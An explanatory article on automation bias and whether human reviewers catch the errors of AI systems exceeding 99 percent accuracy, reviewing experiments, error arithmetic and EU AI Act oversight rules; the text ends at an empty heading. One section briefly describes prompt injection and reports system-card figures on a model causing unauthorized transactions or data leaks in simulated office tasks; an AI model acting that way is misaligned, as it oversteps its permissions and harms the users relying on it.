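# Extrapolating Automation-Bias Experiments to AI That Is More Than 99 Percent Accurate

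## What is automation bias, and why does accuracy above 99 percent raise a new question?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, documented it in aviation and in monitoring tasks long before current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI's risks, describes evidence of the same tendency in people who use AI, including in medical diagnosis. According to the report, the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

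A person who relies on an automated aid can make two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person fails to notice a problem because the aid missed it. Suppose a pharmacy's software screens prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, but its database lacks a drug that came on the market last month. The software gives no warning, and a pharmacist who would have spotted the combination on a paper prescription hands over both drugs. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation system past a no-entry sign and the wrong way into a one-way street.

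Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on such lapses. They found that imperfect aids led both novices and experts to make omission and commission errors. The bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. They also reviewed research on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less often than its failures warrant. For example, a technician who answers email while supervising a bottling line is complacent if he checks the pressure gauge twice a shift although the valve sticks every hour. Complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both.

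Each definition includes a standard for how much checking is "enough" or how much monitoring a machine's failures "warrant", and that standard depends on how often the machine fails. In most of the experiments, the aid was wrong in 5 to 30 percent of cases or more, and a person who stopped checking it was usually making a mistake. If an AI is wrong only once in a thousand outputs, people may well catch a smaller share of its errors. Whether this leads to more harm and whether it is unreasonable are separate questions, and some arithmetic helps to distinguish them.

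### Errors that escape

The error rate is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, so an accuracy of 99.9 percent is an error rate of 0.1 percent. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the human checker detects. An escaped error is an AI error that the checker lets through. As a share of all outputs,

escaped errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

and multiplying by the number of outputs gives a count. Here are 10,000 outputs under different assumptions. The catch rates are invented for illustration.

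| AI accuracy | Errors made | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0% (nobody checks) | 0 | 10 |

The checker catches a much smaller share of errors in the middle row than in the top row, yet only 7 errors escape instead of 200. The improvement does not depend on the checker's 30 percent catch rate, because 10 errors would escape without any checking, a twentieth of the old number. More generally, once the AI's error rate falls below the old rate of escaped errors (2 percent of outputs in the top row), fewer errors escape than before even with no human checking.

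### Why the catch rate still matters

If we only count errors, a collapse in human vigilance could therefore go almost unnoticed. But that count leaves out the time spent checking. Suppose each review takes one minute. At 90 percent accuracy and an 80 percent catch rate, the checker finds an error every twelve and a half minutes. At 99.9 percent accuracy and a 30 percent catch rate, 10,000 reviews take about 167 hours and turn up three errors, or one for every 56 hours of work. If the catch rate had stayed at 80 percent, the checker would find one about every 21 hours. Judging whether either is a sensible use of a skilled person's time requires knowing both the catch rate and how much damage an escaped error does.

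Checkers can also introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own, as *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), points out. In the example, 9,990 of the 10,000 outputs are correct. A checker who wrongly "corrects" one in a thousand of those adds about ten errors while removing three.

Errors also differ in severity. Of the ten in the batch, nine might be misspelt names and the tenth a dose of medicine ten times too high. If the catch rate falls from 80 to 30 percent, the chance that the overdose gets through to the patient rises from 20 to 70 percent, however rare such mistakes are elsewhere. This assumes that the checker is as likely to notice the overdose as a misspelling. If severe errors are harder to notice than trivial ones, the average catch rate overstates how well checking protects patients.

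The catch rate matters most to anyone who must argue in advance that a system is safe. Such arguments often rely on layers of protection, each stopping part of what got past the one before. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as one such "control and safety layer", embedded in a larger structure for managing risk. Suppose an operator has to show that no more than one output in 100,000 will be both wrong and uncorrected. An AI that makes one error per 1,000 outputs, followed by a reviewer who catches 99 percent of errors, would meet the target. If the reviewer catches only 30 percent, 70 outputs in 100,000 will be wrong and uncorrected.

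The multiplication is valid only if the 99 percent catch rate was measured on errors this rare. A catch rate from a trial in which one output in ten was wrong may not hold when one in a thousand is, because the reviewer's vigilance may depend on how often the AI fails. If it does, each improvement in the AI makes the reviewer slightly less vigilant, and an argument that treats the AI's accuracy and the reviewer's catch rate as independent is too optimistic.

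*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, holds that a record of human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted item is correct. This matters especially at 99.9 percent accuracy, where a reviewer who approves 10,000 outputs without reading them will leave nearly the same log as one who studies each output, because almost every output deserves approval.

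The AI can also get worse. Gaube and colleagues list model drift (a gradual loss of performance), technical faults and deliberate attacks among the causes. If the error rate jumps from 0.1 to 5 percent, a reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors lets through 350 in 10,000 outputs, and one who catches 80 percent lets through 100. The reviewer may become more alert once errors are common, but that takes time and skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) focuses on the skill: how much ability to check an organization needs when its automated check fails, how long that ability lasts without use, and how long it takes to rebuild.

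### The human layer in European law

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, to override it and to stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

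Making people aware of automation bias may not help much, if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instruction does not prevent it. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. It directs oversight especially at the risks that remain after the other requirements are met, so it relies on people most where a good system's errors are rarest and the experiments provide the least evidence.

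The article goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. If each checker independently catches 30 percent of false matches, adding the second reduces the share that gets through from 70 percent to 49 percent, which is still almost half.

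These obligations do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports that amendments now in force moved the start date for the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as lifts and toys, the date is 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

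### What counts as one output

The examples so far have treated an output as a single thing that is either right or wrong. Much of what AI produces has many parts, and its accuracy then depends on which part one counts. Take a report that contains 500 figures, each right with probability 0.999. The probability that all of them are right is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, which is about 0.61. So 39 percent of such reports contain at least one wrong figure. The same AI is 99.9 percent accurate per figure and 61 percent accurate per report. (The calculation assumes that errors fall independently. If they come in clumps, as when one misread column spoils twenty figures at once, more of the reports will be clean.)

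Whether errors are counted per report or per figure affects the checker's situation as well as the accuracy score. An accountant who is told each week which reports were faulty learns that two in five were, which is good reason to stay alert. While checking individual figures, the same accountant sees 999 correct ones for every wrong one. Experiments with error rates of 39 percent and 0.1 percent could both pass as models of this job, but they might give very different catch rates.

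Real systems show the same gap. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) that 93.9 percent of ChatGPT answers were free of errors when the model could search the web, and noted that error rates per claim are far lower because most answers contain many claims. Aigazine, a news site, took the corresponding figures from the charts OpenAI published with the model: 0.8 percent of claims were wrong, while 5.8 percent of responses had at least one major error. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 was therefore already more than 99 percent accurate when measured by claim, but well below that when measured by response.

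Both measures rely on other AI models for grading, and OpenAI warned that these graders may also make mistakes. Such mistakes matter more as the error rate falls. If a grader wrongly marked one in 200 correct claims as wrong, those mistakes alone would account for more than half of a 0.8 percent error rate.

### Where AI is above 99 percent in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much AI accuracy can vary by task. At launch, OpenAI reported that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, and 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 had scored 14.6 percent on that tier nine months earlier. But OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 percent for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer to finish office-style tasks.

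Security tests show a similar spread. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's request. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, Astra resisted such attacks 99.79 percent of the time on an internal test. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company that develops tools for attacking AI systems, attackers had up to 15 attempts at each scenario, and the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5 percent. The two tests use different attacks, but part of the gap arises because the benchmark figure covers up to 15 attempts rather than one. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 8.5 percent over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6 percent per attempt, so Astra would resist more than 99 percent of individual attempts.

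In simulated office work with default safeguards, 3.0 percent of Astra's tasks ended in an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized transaction or a data leak. OpenAI made those tasks deliberately tricky, with ambiguous instructions and look-alike files, so the rate should be lower in ordinary office work.

It is harder to judge whether AI exceeds 99 percent accuracy on factual questions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2's rate of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) was below 1 percent in five fields, including finance and tax, when the model could browse the web. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes research in which major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57 percent of cases. The two results come from different questions and scoring, so both could be right.

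Published error rates can also overstate everyday error. The factual tests in the GPT-6 Astra card use conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests should be much higher than in ordinary use. A bank or hospital that wants to know whether the AI output its reviewers see is more than 99 percent accurate would have to measure the accuracy of its own outputs, in the unit those reviewers check.

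## What did experiments with aids that are right 50 to 95 percent of the time find?

The idea that vigilance depends on how often a machine fails comes mostly from experiments in which the machine failed often. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to show that complacency harms performance. Forty people operated a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to notice themselves.

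For some participants the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with the alternating one. The alternating routine's average reliability lay between the two constant settings, so average reliability does not explain the gap. People seem to monitor a machine less closely when it fails at a steady rate than when its performance changes.

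An AI that makes one error per thousand outputs probably resembles the constant routine. A reviewer who reads 100 outputs a day would meet an error about once every two working weeks, too seldom to notice whether the rate had changed. But when watching for malfunctions was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and equally well with the constant and variable routines.

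### Does the level of reliability matter?

May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) varied the automation's reliability and found that people detected more of its failures when it was less reliable. But even with an unreliable system, they detected fewer problems than people who monitored without automation.

By contrast, in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found that people detected failures about equally well on automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. The 96 participants watched the displays at the same time, and eye tracking showed that they also spread their attention about equally. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people form one level of trust for the whole system. If so, participants were responding to an average reliability of about 83 percent on every display, and the experiment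 could not show what happens when everything a person checks is 95 percent reliable.

The same participants failed to notice the automation's misses (problems it overlooked) about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms (reports of problems that didn't exist). A false alarm at least gives the person something to look at. For the same reason, a warning missing from an AI's summary of a contract may be harder to spot than an invented one.

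The broadest evidence on checking is *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with an imperfect warning system. For every ten-point rise in the share of alarms that were real, people acted on alarms without verifying them about 7 points more often and cross-checked the underlying evidence about 5 points less often. When the system stayed quiet, people cross-checked 9 points less often for every ten-point rise in the share of silences that were justified. The cross-checking figures are rough because they come from only three articles for alarms and two for silences. They also measure only how often people looked at the evidence, and people can look without seeing the error.

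### The 70 percent threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid must be for people to do better with it than without it. They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people using an imperfect aid and people working alone. They scored most comparisons 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A straight line fitted to the scores against reliability crossed zero at 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77. By this estimate, an aid that is less than about 70 percent reliable is more likely to hurt performance than to help it.

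Later work still repeats the figure. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), for example, puts the threshold at 70 to 75 percent. The threshold is less certain than that suggests. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used the size of each effect instead of a score for its statistical significance, and had 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They estimated that an aid neither helps nor hurts when it is right 65 percent of the time, with an interval from 39 to 72 percent. Only two of the 12 studies showed people doing worse with an aid, and both came from one research group. Without those two studies, they could not have estimated a threshold.

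Both analyses measured how well the person and the aid did together, not what share of the aid's errors the person caught. Joint performance can improve even as that share falls. The threshold therefore helps in deciding whether to deploy a mediocre aid, but is of little help with an excellent one.

The list that Rein and colleagues compiled does allow a test of the common claim that most such research used aids between 70 and 95 percent reliable. Of the 34 comparisons, 20 fall in that range, 11 fall below it and three above it. Ten of the 12 studies include at least one aid in the range. The claim holds, then, but a third of the comparisons involved aids even worse than it implies. The highest figure is 98 percent. (The list leaves out perfectly reliable aids and studies with no comparable group working unaided, such as Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments.)

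Even the 98 percent figure needs careful interpretation, because studies define reliability differently. Parasuraman and colleagues defined it as the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected, which ignores all the moments when nothing was wrong. Rein and colleagues counted every correct response, including correctly giving no warning. In one of the experiments on their list, by Hitchcock and colleagues (2003), an aid with 95 percent reliability detected only 40 percent of the signals. It scored well because signals were rare, about one event in 25 judging by the published rates, so giving no warning was usually correct. An aid that never gave a warning would have scored about 96 percent.

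The aircraft tool had the same problem. Its reliability was above the confidence interval for the threshold when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for the many aircraft pairs it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they did not.

### Experiments with modern AI

Recent experiments use language models, and participants check written answers instead of dials. Of these, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a highly accurate aid. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The researchers trained 66 law students to check whether requests for these judgments met seven legal requirements, and assigned each student 12 cases. Some students worked with an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that recommended an answer for each requirement and cited the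 passages it relied on.

The assistant was right on 87 to 98 percent of items, depending on the requirement. It made about one wrong recommendation for every two cases, or about six across a student's 12 cases. Students with the assistant were right on about 94 percent of requirements, compared with 88 percent for those without it, and worked 26 percent faster. Those with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few on items that unaided students would have got right.

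Those averages also show that students added errors of their own. The assistant alone, at 93 percent accuracy, made about 0.51 errors per case, only slightly more than the roughly 0.44 made by students using it. If students caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, those mistakes accounted for fewer than 0.26 of the remaining errors per case. The other errors, at least two in five of those that remained, must have arisen when students overruled a correct recommendation or ran out of time.

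The experiment did not test whether students would notice a missed defect at the accuracies closest to those of AI above 99 percent. The assistant did best on two requirements, at 96 and 98 percent, but none of the cases had a real defect on either one. All its mistakes there were therefore false flags, the kind of error that Foroughi and colleagues found easier to notice.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied people who judged whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, and individual people on 75.1 percent. People did better than the AI only on sentences where it was least confident, so the main analysis covers 280 of those. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of them. Ten groups of about 72 people saw different amounts of the AI's work.

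When the AI was wrong about a sentence, people working alone were right 61.5 percent of the time. Those who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 64.0 percent of the time, which is no real difference. Those who also saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than people working alone. When the AI was right, accuracy was 71.3 percent for people working alone, 79.3 percent for those who saw only the search results and quotations, and about 85 percent for those who also saw the reasoning and verdict.

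People working alone were ten points less accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong than on the ones it got right, so some of the AI's mistakes were on sentences that are hard for anyone. Even a perfectly diligent checker will therefore miss some of the AI's errors for reasons unrelated to automation bias.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried something similar with questions on general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. They picked the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, and it answered 37.7 percent of them correctly. People answered 28.4 percent correctly unaided and 38.3 percent when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller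 gain could be chance. People improved by adopting the model's correct answers and got little better at rejecting its wrong ones.

A fourth experiment measured reliance without any checking. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. The bids fell much less than the tool's success rate did, though the comparison is loose because the new tasks weren't identical to the old ones.

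The table sets these experiments beside the older ones.

| Study | People | Accuracy of the aid | Errors each person saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 40 | Low or high share of malfunctions detected, constant or alternating | Repeated failures over two hours | Constant reliability led to substantially worse detection, but only alongside other tasks |
| Foroughi and colleagues | 96 | 70, 85 and 95% on different displays | Repeated failures on several displays | Detection mostly unchanged by reliability; people overlooked misses 2.5 times as often as false alarms |
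| Jain and colleagues | About 72 in each of 10 groups | 60.5% on the items analysed, 87.7% on the full set | Roughly 7 to 14 | 64.0% of errors caught with evidence alone, 61.5% with no help, fewer when the AI's verdict and reasoning were visible |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 | 87 to 98%, by requirement | About 6 | Most errors caught; accuracy up 5.3 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 to 5 per question | 37.7% on selected items | About 6 in 10 top answers | Help worked mainly where the AI was right |
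| Anthis and colleagues | 577 | 90, 70 or 50% | 1, 3 or 5 in 10 | Bids fell as errors rose; no checking involved |

The range for Jain and colleagues is an estimate. Each person judged about 36 sentences from a pool of 611 that the AI was unsure about. The AI had got at least 111 of the 611 wrong, and at most 236, which is its total number of errors in the full set.

### Where the results agree

Across these experiments, people fairly consistently follow a more reliable aid more and verify it less. When they can see the aid's verdict and it is wrong, they often do worse than they would have done alone. The main exception is Foroughi and colleagues' flat result, which their study design may explain.

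Competing work also consistently makes people worse at catching an aid's errors. Parasuraman and colleagues saw no complacency when monitoring was the only task, and Foroughi and colleagues saw worse detection under high workload. Yet the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study had no second task and still followed the AI when it was wrong. The difference is probably how much effort a check takes. Seeing that a gauge is out of range takes a glance, while checking a factual claim can take several web searches. A second task leaves less time for even a glance, and hard material makes checking laborious even when there is nothing else to do. Both groups that did fairly well on the AI's errors, the law students and the fact-checkers who saw only evidence, had the relevant passages in front of them.

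The size of the effect is unsettled. Catch rates in these studies range from about three in five to an unspecified "majority", on tasks that differ in almost every way. The effect also varies with experience. When Jain and colleagues ran a third round with more practised raters, the selected evidence no longer helped, and showing the raters the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall on the hard sentences.

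Other evidence points away from blind trust. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60, 85 or 96 percent reliable in a simple detection task. The two better aids improved performance, but similar earlier studies had found that people fall well short of the best result they could reach with an aid. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) concludes from such work that people depend more on a better aid, but by less than the improvement warrants, so they fall further behind the ideal as the aid gets better. The bids for the diagram tool fit that pattern, with a gap of 4 cents at 50 percent accuracy and 18 cents at 90.

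This complicates the worry about near-perfect AI. If people keep overruling a 96 percent accurate aid more than they should, they are still somewhat vigilant and may catch a fair share of errors at higher accuracy. But they would also keep making the mistaken corrections described earlier.

### Why the aids in experiments are wrong so often

Suppose each participant judges 100 items, which is a long session unless each judgment takes only a glance. An aid that is 80 percent accurate gives each person 20 errors to catch or miss. An aid that is 99 percent accurate gives each person one error on average, and if errors fall at random, 37 percent of participants will see none. Someone who sees a single error has a catch rate of either 0 or 100 percent. An experimenter who wants to compare two displays or two levels of workload with about a hundred participants will therefore choose the 80 percent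 aid.

Xu and colleagues dropped one of their nine question sets from their experiments on combining human and AI answers. They said it left too little room for people to improve on the AI. The set was SimpleQA Verified, a collection of short factual questions, and GPT-5-mini answered 98.3 percent of the test items correctly, making three errors in 180 questions. It was the only one of the nine sets on which the AI came close to being more than 99 percent accurate.

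Selecting items by the AI's confidence raises the error rate further. The fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study was wrong on about one sentence in eight overall, but on two in five of the sentences in the main analysis. They sensibly wanted to send people the cases where human judgment could help. But a rater who sees an error every few minutes has good reason to stay sceptical, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the same rater would achieve on the AI's whole output.

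The selection also changes which errors people see. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were in sentences outside the 280 selected, where the AI was more confident. If a better AI stops making the mistakes it was unsure about, the confident mistakes will remain, and the main analysis does not measure how many of them people would catch. They may be harder to catch, because an AI that is confidently wrong probably gives a checker fewer signs of a mistake.

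Experimenters also tend to warn participants that the aid can be wrong. Wickens and Dixon included only studies whose participants had met the aid's errors in training or at least knew it was imperfect. Jain and colleagues told raters in several places that the AI's material could mislead them, and the law students practised on both acceptable and defective cases before they began. This preparation is very different from the experience of a clerk who has approved several thousand correct recommendations in a row.

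In an experiment that imitates the clerk's situation, each participant will see very few errors. Some researchers have built experiments around a single error.

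## Do people notice when a nearly perfect system fails once?

*Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to the clerk's situation. For 40 minutes, 73 people supervised an automated search of three feeds and had to notice if it made a mistake. The system made two mistakes, missing something it should have reported and reporting something that was not there. Only 34 percent of participants caught the miss, while 67 percent caught the false alarm.

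With so few people, the figures are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share who noticed the error runs from about 24 to 46 percent for the miss and from about 56 to 77 percent for the false alarm. The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. Participants failed to notice the miss twice as often as the false alarm, and the ratio was about 2.5 in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, which used displays that were 70 to 95 percent reliable. Near-perfect reliability does not seem to remove people's tendency to overlook misses more often than false alarms.

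Participants who noticed the failures trusted the system less afterwards. Those who did not notice trusted it more, which was sensible given the flawless record they had seen. The error rate a checker sees is the true error rate multiplied by the catch rate. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the checker catches 34 percent of its errors, the AI will seem to be wrong about once in 2,900. If the extra trust makes the checker look less carefully, the catch rate falls and the AI seems even more accurate. An experiment with two failures is too short to show whether trust keeps rising in this way, or where it would stop.

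Eye tracking showed that people who caught the failures looked at the centre feed for longer and returned to it more often than those who missed them. People who caught the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of eye movements in the two minutes around it. Half of that period came after the false alarm, so some of the complexity may be a reaction to noticing something odd.

### How close to perfect the system was

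Two errors in 40 minutes can be a high or a low error rate, depending on how many decisions the system made. If it made one decision every 20 seconds on each of the three feeds, it made 360 and was wrong on 0.6 percent of them. If it made one per feed every minute, it made 120 and was wrong on 1.7 percent. A person who spends a minute on each output gets through 40 in a 40-minute session, so a single error is an error rate of 2.5 percent. For a single error to represent 99.9 percent accuracy, the session would have to include 1,000 outputs and, at that pace, last almost 17 hours.

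The systems in these experiments are therefore "nearly perfect" mainly in that participants have seen no failures before the one being studied. That is an important feature of work with very accurate AI, but a person who has seen 40 correct outputs has much less reason for confidence than one who has seen 4,000.

It is also unclear how many of the 66 percent who overlooked the miss did so because the system was nearly perfect. Every participant supervised the same system, so there was no comparison group with a less reliable system or with none. Perhaps the target was hard to see and most people would have overlooked it anyway. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary either the system's reliability or what people believe about it.

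### Varying reliability, experience and expectations

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers varied the system's reliability and also tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. They concluded that reliability at realistic levels severely impaired monitoring. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well.

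Bailey (2004), the dissertation behind the article, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, also reports that monitoring of highly reliable systems continued to decline as participants gained experience. People who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation monitored less well overall. Task complexity was among the strongest influences: people did worse on the more mentally demanding tasks, and their monitoring of those tasks also declined with experience.

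These results suggest that single-session experiments overstate how well people monitor in the long run. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), people were less likely to detect the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. Fatigue from watching for rare events could explain a decline within one session, but it is a weaker explanation for a decline across several sessions, where people have had a chance to recover and have learned mainly that the system works.

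People's expectations don't come only from experience. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) varied what people expected while keeping what they experienced the same. Participants worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation, with automation that detected and resolved conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other). The researchers told them how reliable to expect the automation to be, and it missed one conflict at a time when they expected either high or low reliability. Participants detected the missed conflict better when they expected low reliability. Because nobody had yet seen the automation fail, the instructions must have produced the difference.

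This seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Both could be true if a general warning that a system can fail does little, while information about when it is more likely to fail helps people direct their attention. For AI output, the equivalent would be a label on the riskier items. Suppose an AI is wrong on 0.1 percent of outputs, and half of its errors fall in a labelled group that makes up 5 percent of the total. The error rate within the group is then 1 percent. Each item a reviewer checks there is ten times as likely to contain an error as the average output, though 99 of every 100 labelled items will still be correct.

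Trust in the automation rose during the session until the failure. Participants also reported feeling less engaged in the task when they had automation. Their workload fell, but they did no better on the work they still did by hand. Organizations cannot assume that reviewers will use the time AI saves them to check more deeply.

### One failure after several drives

Researchers have tried longer exposure with partially automated cars, which steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people drove repeatedly with a system that worked reliably until it failed at the end of the last drive. Of the 22 drivers, 19 intervened only after the car had passed a speed limit sign and was already breaking the limit. For eight of those 19, the time left before a collision fell below 1.5 seconds, the researchers'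 threshold for a critical situation. Two drivers hit an obstacle.

The number of failures is 19 or two, depending on what counts as noticing, and the same difficulty affects any comparison with AI output. Most of these late drivers still avoided a crash because an obstacle gets larger until even an inattentive driver sees it. A wrong figure in a report looks no different after an hour, and the reviewer's chance to catch it ends when they approve the report. The late interventions are probably the better guide to how people check text, and the collisions to physical systems whose failures become more obvious with time.

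Trust grew a little over the early drives and then stayed fairly stable. This roughly agrees with earlier research, where trust in a simpler system levelled off after five drives. If monitoring followed trust, a few sessions would be enough to show how people behave after a year. But Bailey found that monitoring of highly reliable systems was still getting worse as people gained experience. The tasks were too different to say which pattern would hold for someone reviewing documents.

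### Two layers of automation

People often miss these failures, and one response is to add a second automated tool that directs their attention. A simulated air traffic control experiment tested this with 192 people, each of whom faced one failure. One tool highlighted conflicts and near misses between aircraft but left the person to resolve the conflicts. A more capable tool resolved them itself.

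The comparison group had only the resolving tool, which failed once. Participants who also had a working highlighter missed that failure 8 percentage points less often and detected it about 24 seconds sooner. When both tools failed on the same conflict, people with both tools missed it 15 points more often than the comparison group. People who had only the highlighter did worst. When it failed, they missed the conflict 42 points more often than the comparison group, apparently because they relied on it to show them where to look.

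These figures allow a rough estimate of when the second tool is worth having. Let *p* be the share of the resolving tool's failures on which the highlighter also fails. The highlighter reduces missed failures by 8 points in the other cases and increases them by 15 points in these, so it helps overall if

8 × (1 − *p*) > 15 × *p*

which means that *p* must be below about 35 percent. (This assumes that the two effects stay the same however often the tools fail, which a single failure cannot establish.) A highlighter may look excellent on its own and still miss this target. If a company uses the same AI model to write a summary and to flag the summary's mistakes, the flags may be absent exactly where the summary is wrong. A highlighter that is 99 percent accurate across all cases could still fail on half of the few cases that matter.

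### Pilots and their first surprise

The largest collection of evidence on rare surprises comes from aviation. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 studies to predict how pilots would cope with new technology planned for US airspace. In each study, pilots in realistic simulators faced an unexpected event, such as another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path or a warning light on the instrument panel. In most cases the pilot was not checking an automated system's answer, so the studies are better evidence about surprise in general than about automation bias.

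The researchers called an event a black swan if it was the first or only abnormal event in an experiment, such as a problem on the last of a series of routine landings. Gray swans were events that came after an earlier failure, so pilots still did not expect them but knew that things could go wrong. Pilots missed 48 percent of the black swans and 29 percent of the gray swans.

This gap is often called a first-failure effect, meaning that people handle the first failure worse than later ones. The pooled data support this effect less well than the two averages suggest, as the breakdown shows.

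| Events compared | First event missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 48% | 29% |
| Visible through the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| Flights with a head-up display | 37% | 40% |
| Flights without a head-up display | 48% | 28% |

An earlier surprise made no difference to how well pilots noticed events inside the cockpit. This puzzled the researchers, who suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden the effect. An earlier surprise also made no difference on flights with a head-up display, which projects flight information onto a transparent screen in the pilot's forward view.

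The effect appears for events outside the window and on flights without a head-up display, but another piece of equipment complicates both comparisons. Some of the simulators had a "highway in the sky", a display on the instrument panel that shows the planned route as a path to fly along. It holds pilots' attention enough to keep their eyes inside the cockpit. When a first event appeared outside the window, pilots with the highway display missed it 55 percent of the time, and pilots without it missed it 33 percent of the time. The 50 percent figure in the table would result if about three-quarters of those first events came from flights with the highway display.

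Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the display was more common among the first events than among the later ones. Excluding flights with the display from the first events lowers their miss rate outside the window to 33 percent, against 23 percent for later events, so the gap shrinks from 27 points to about 10. This estimate is rough because the later events still include some from flights with the display, and removing them would probably lower the 23 percent and widen the gap.

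The statistical tests are also less decisive than they look. The researchers added up events and misses across studies, which treats each event as independent. But events from the same experiment share a simulator, a scenario and often a pilot, so they provide less information than the same number of independent events would.

Both kinds of event in this comparison are rare, since a pilot who meets a second emergency in a simulator has still met only two. The data suggest that one surprise may make the next a little easier to notice, but they cannot show how a pilot who met emergencies regularly would perform.

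### A model of where people look

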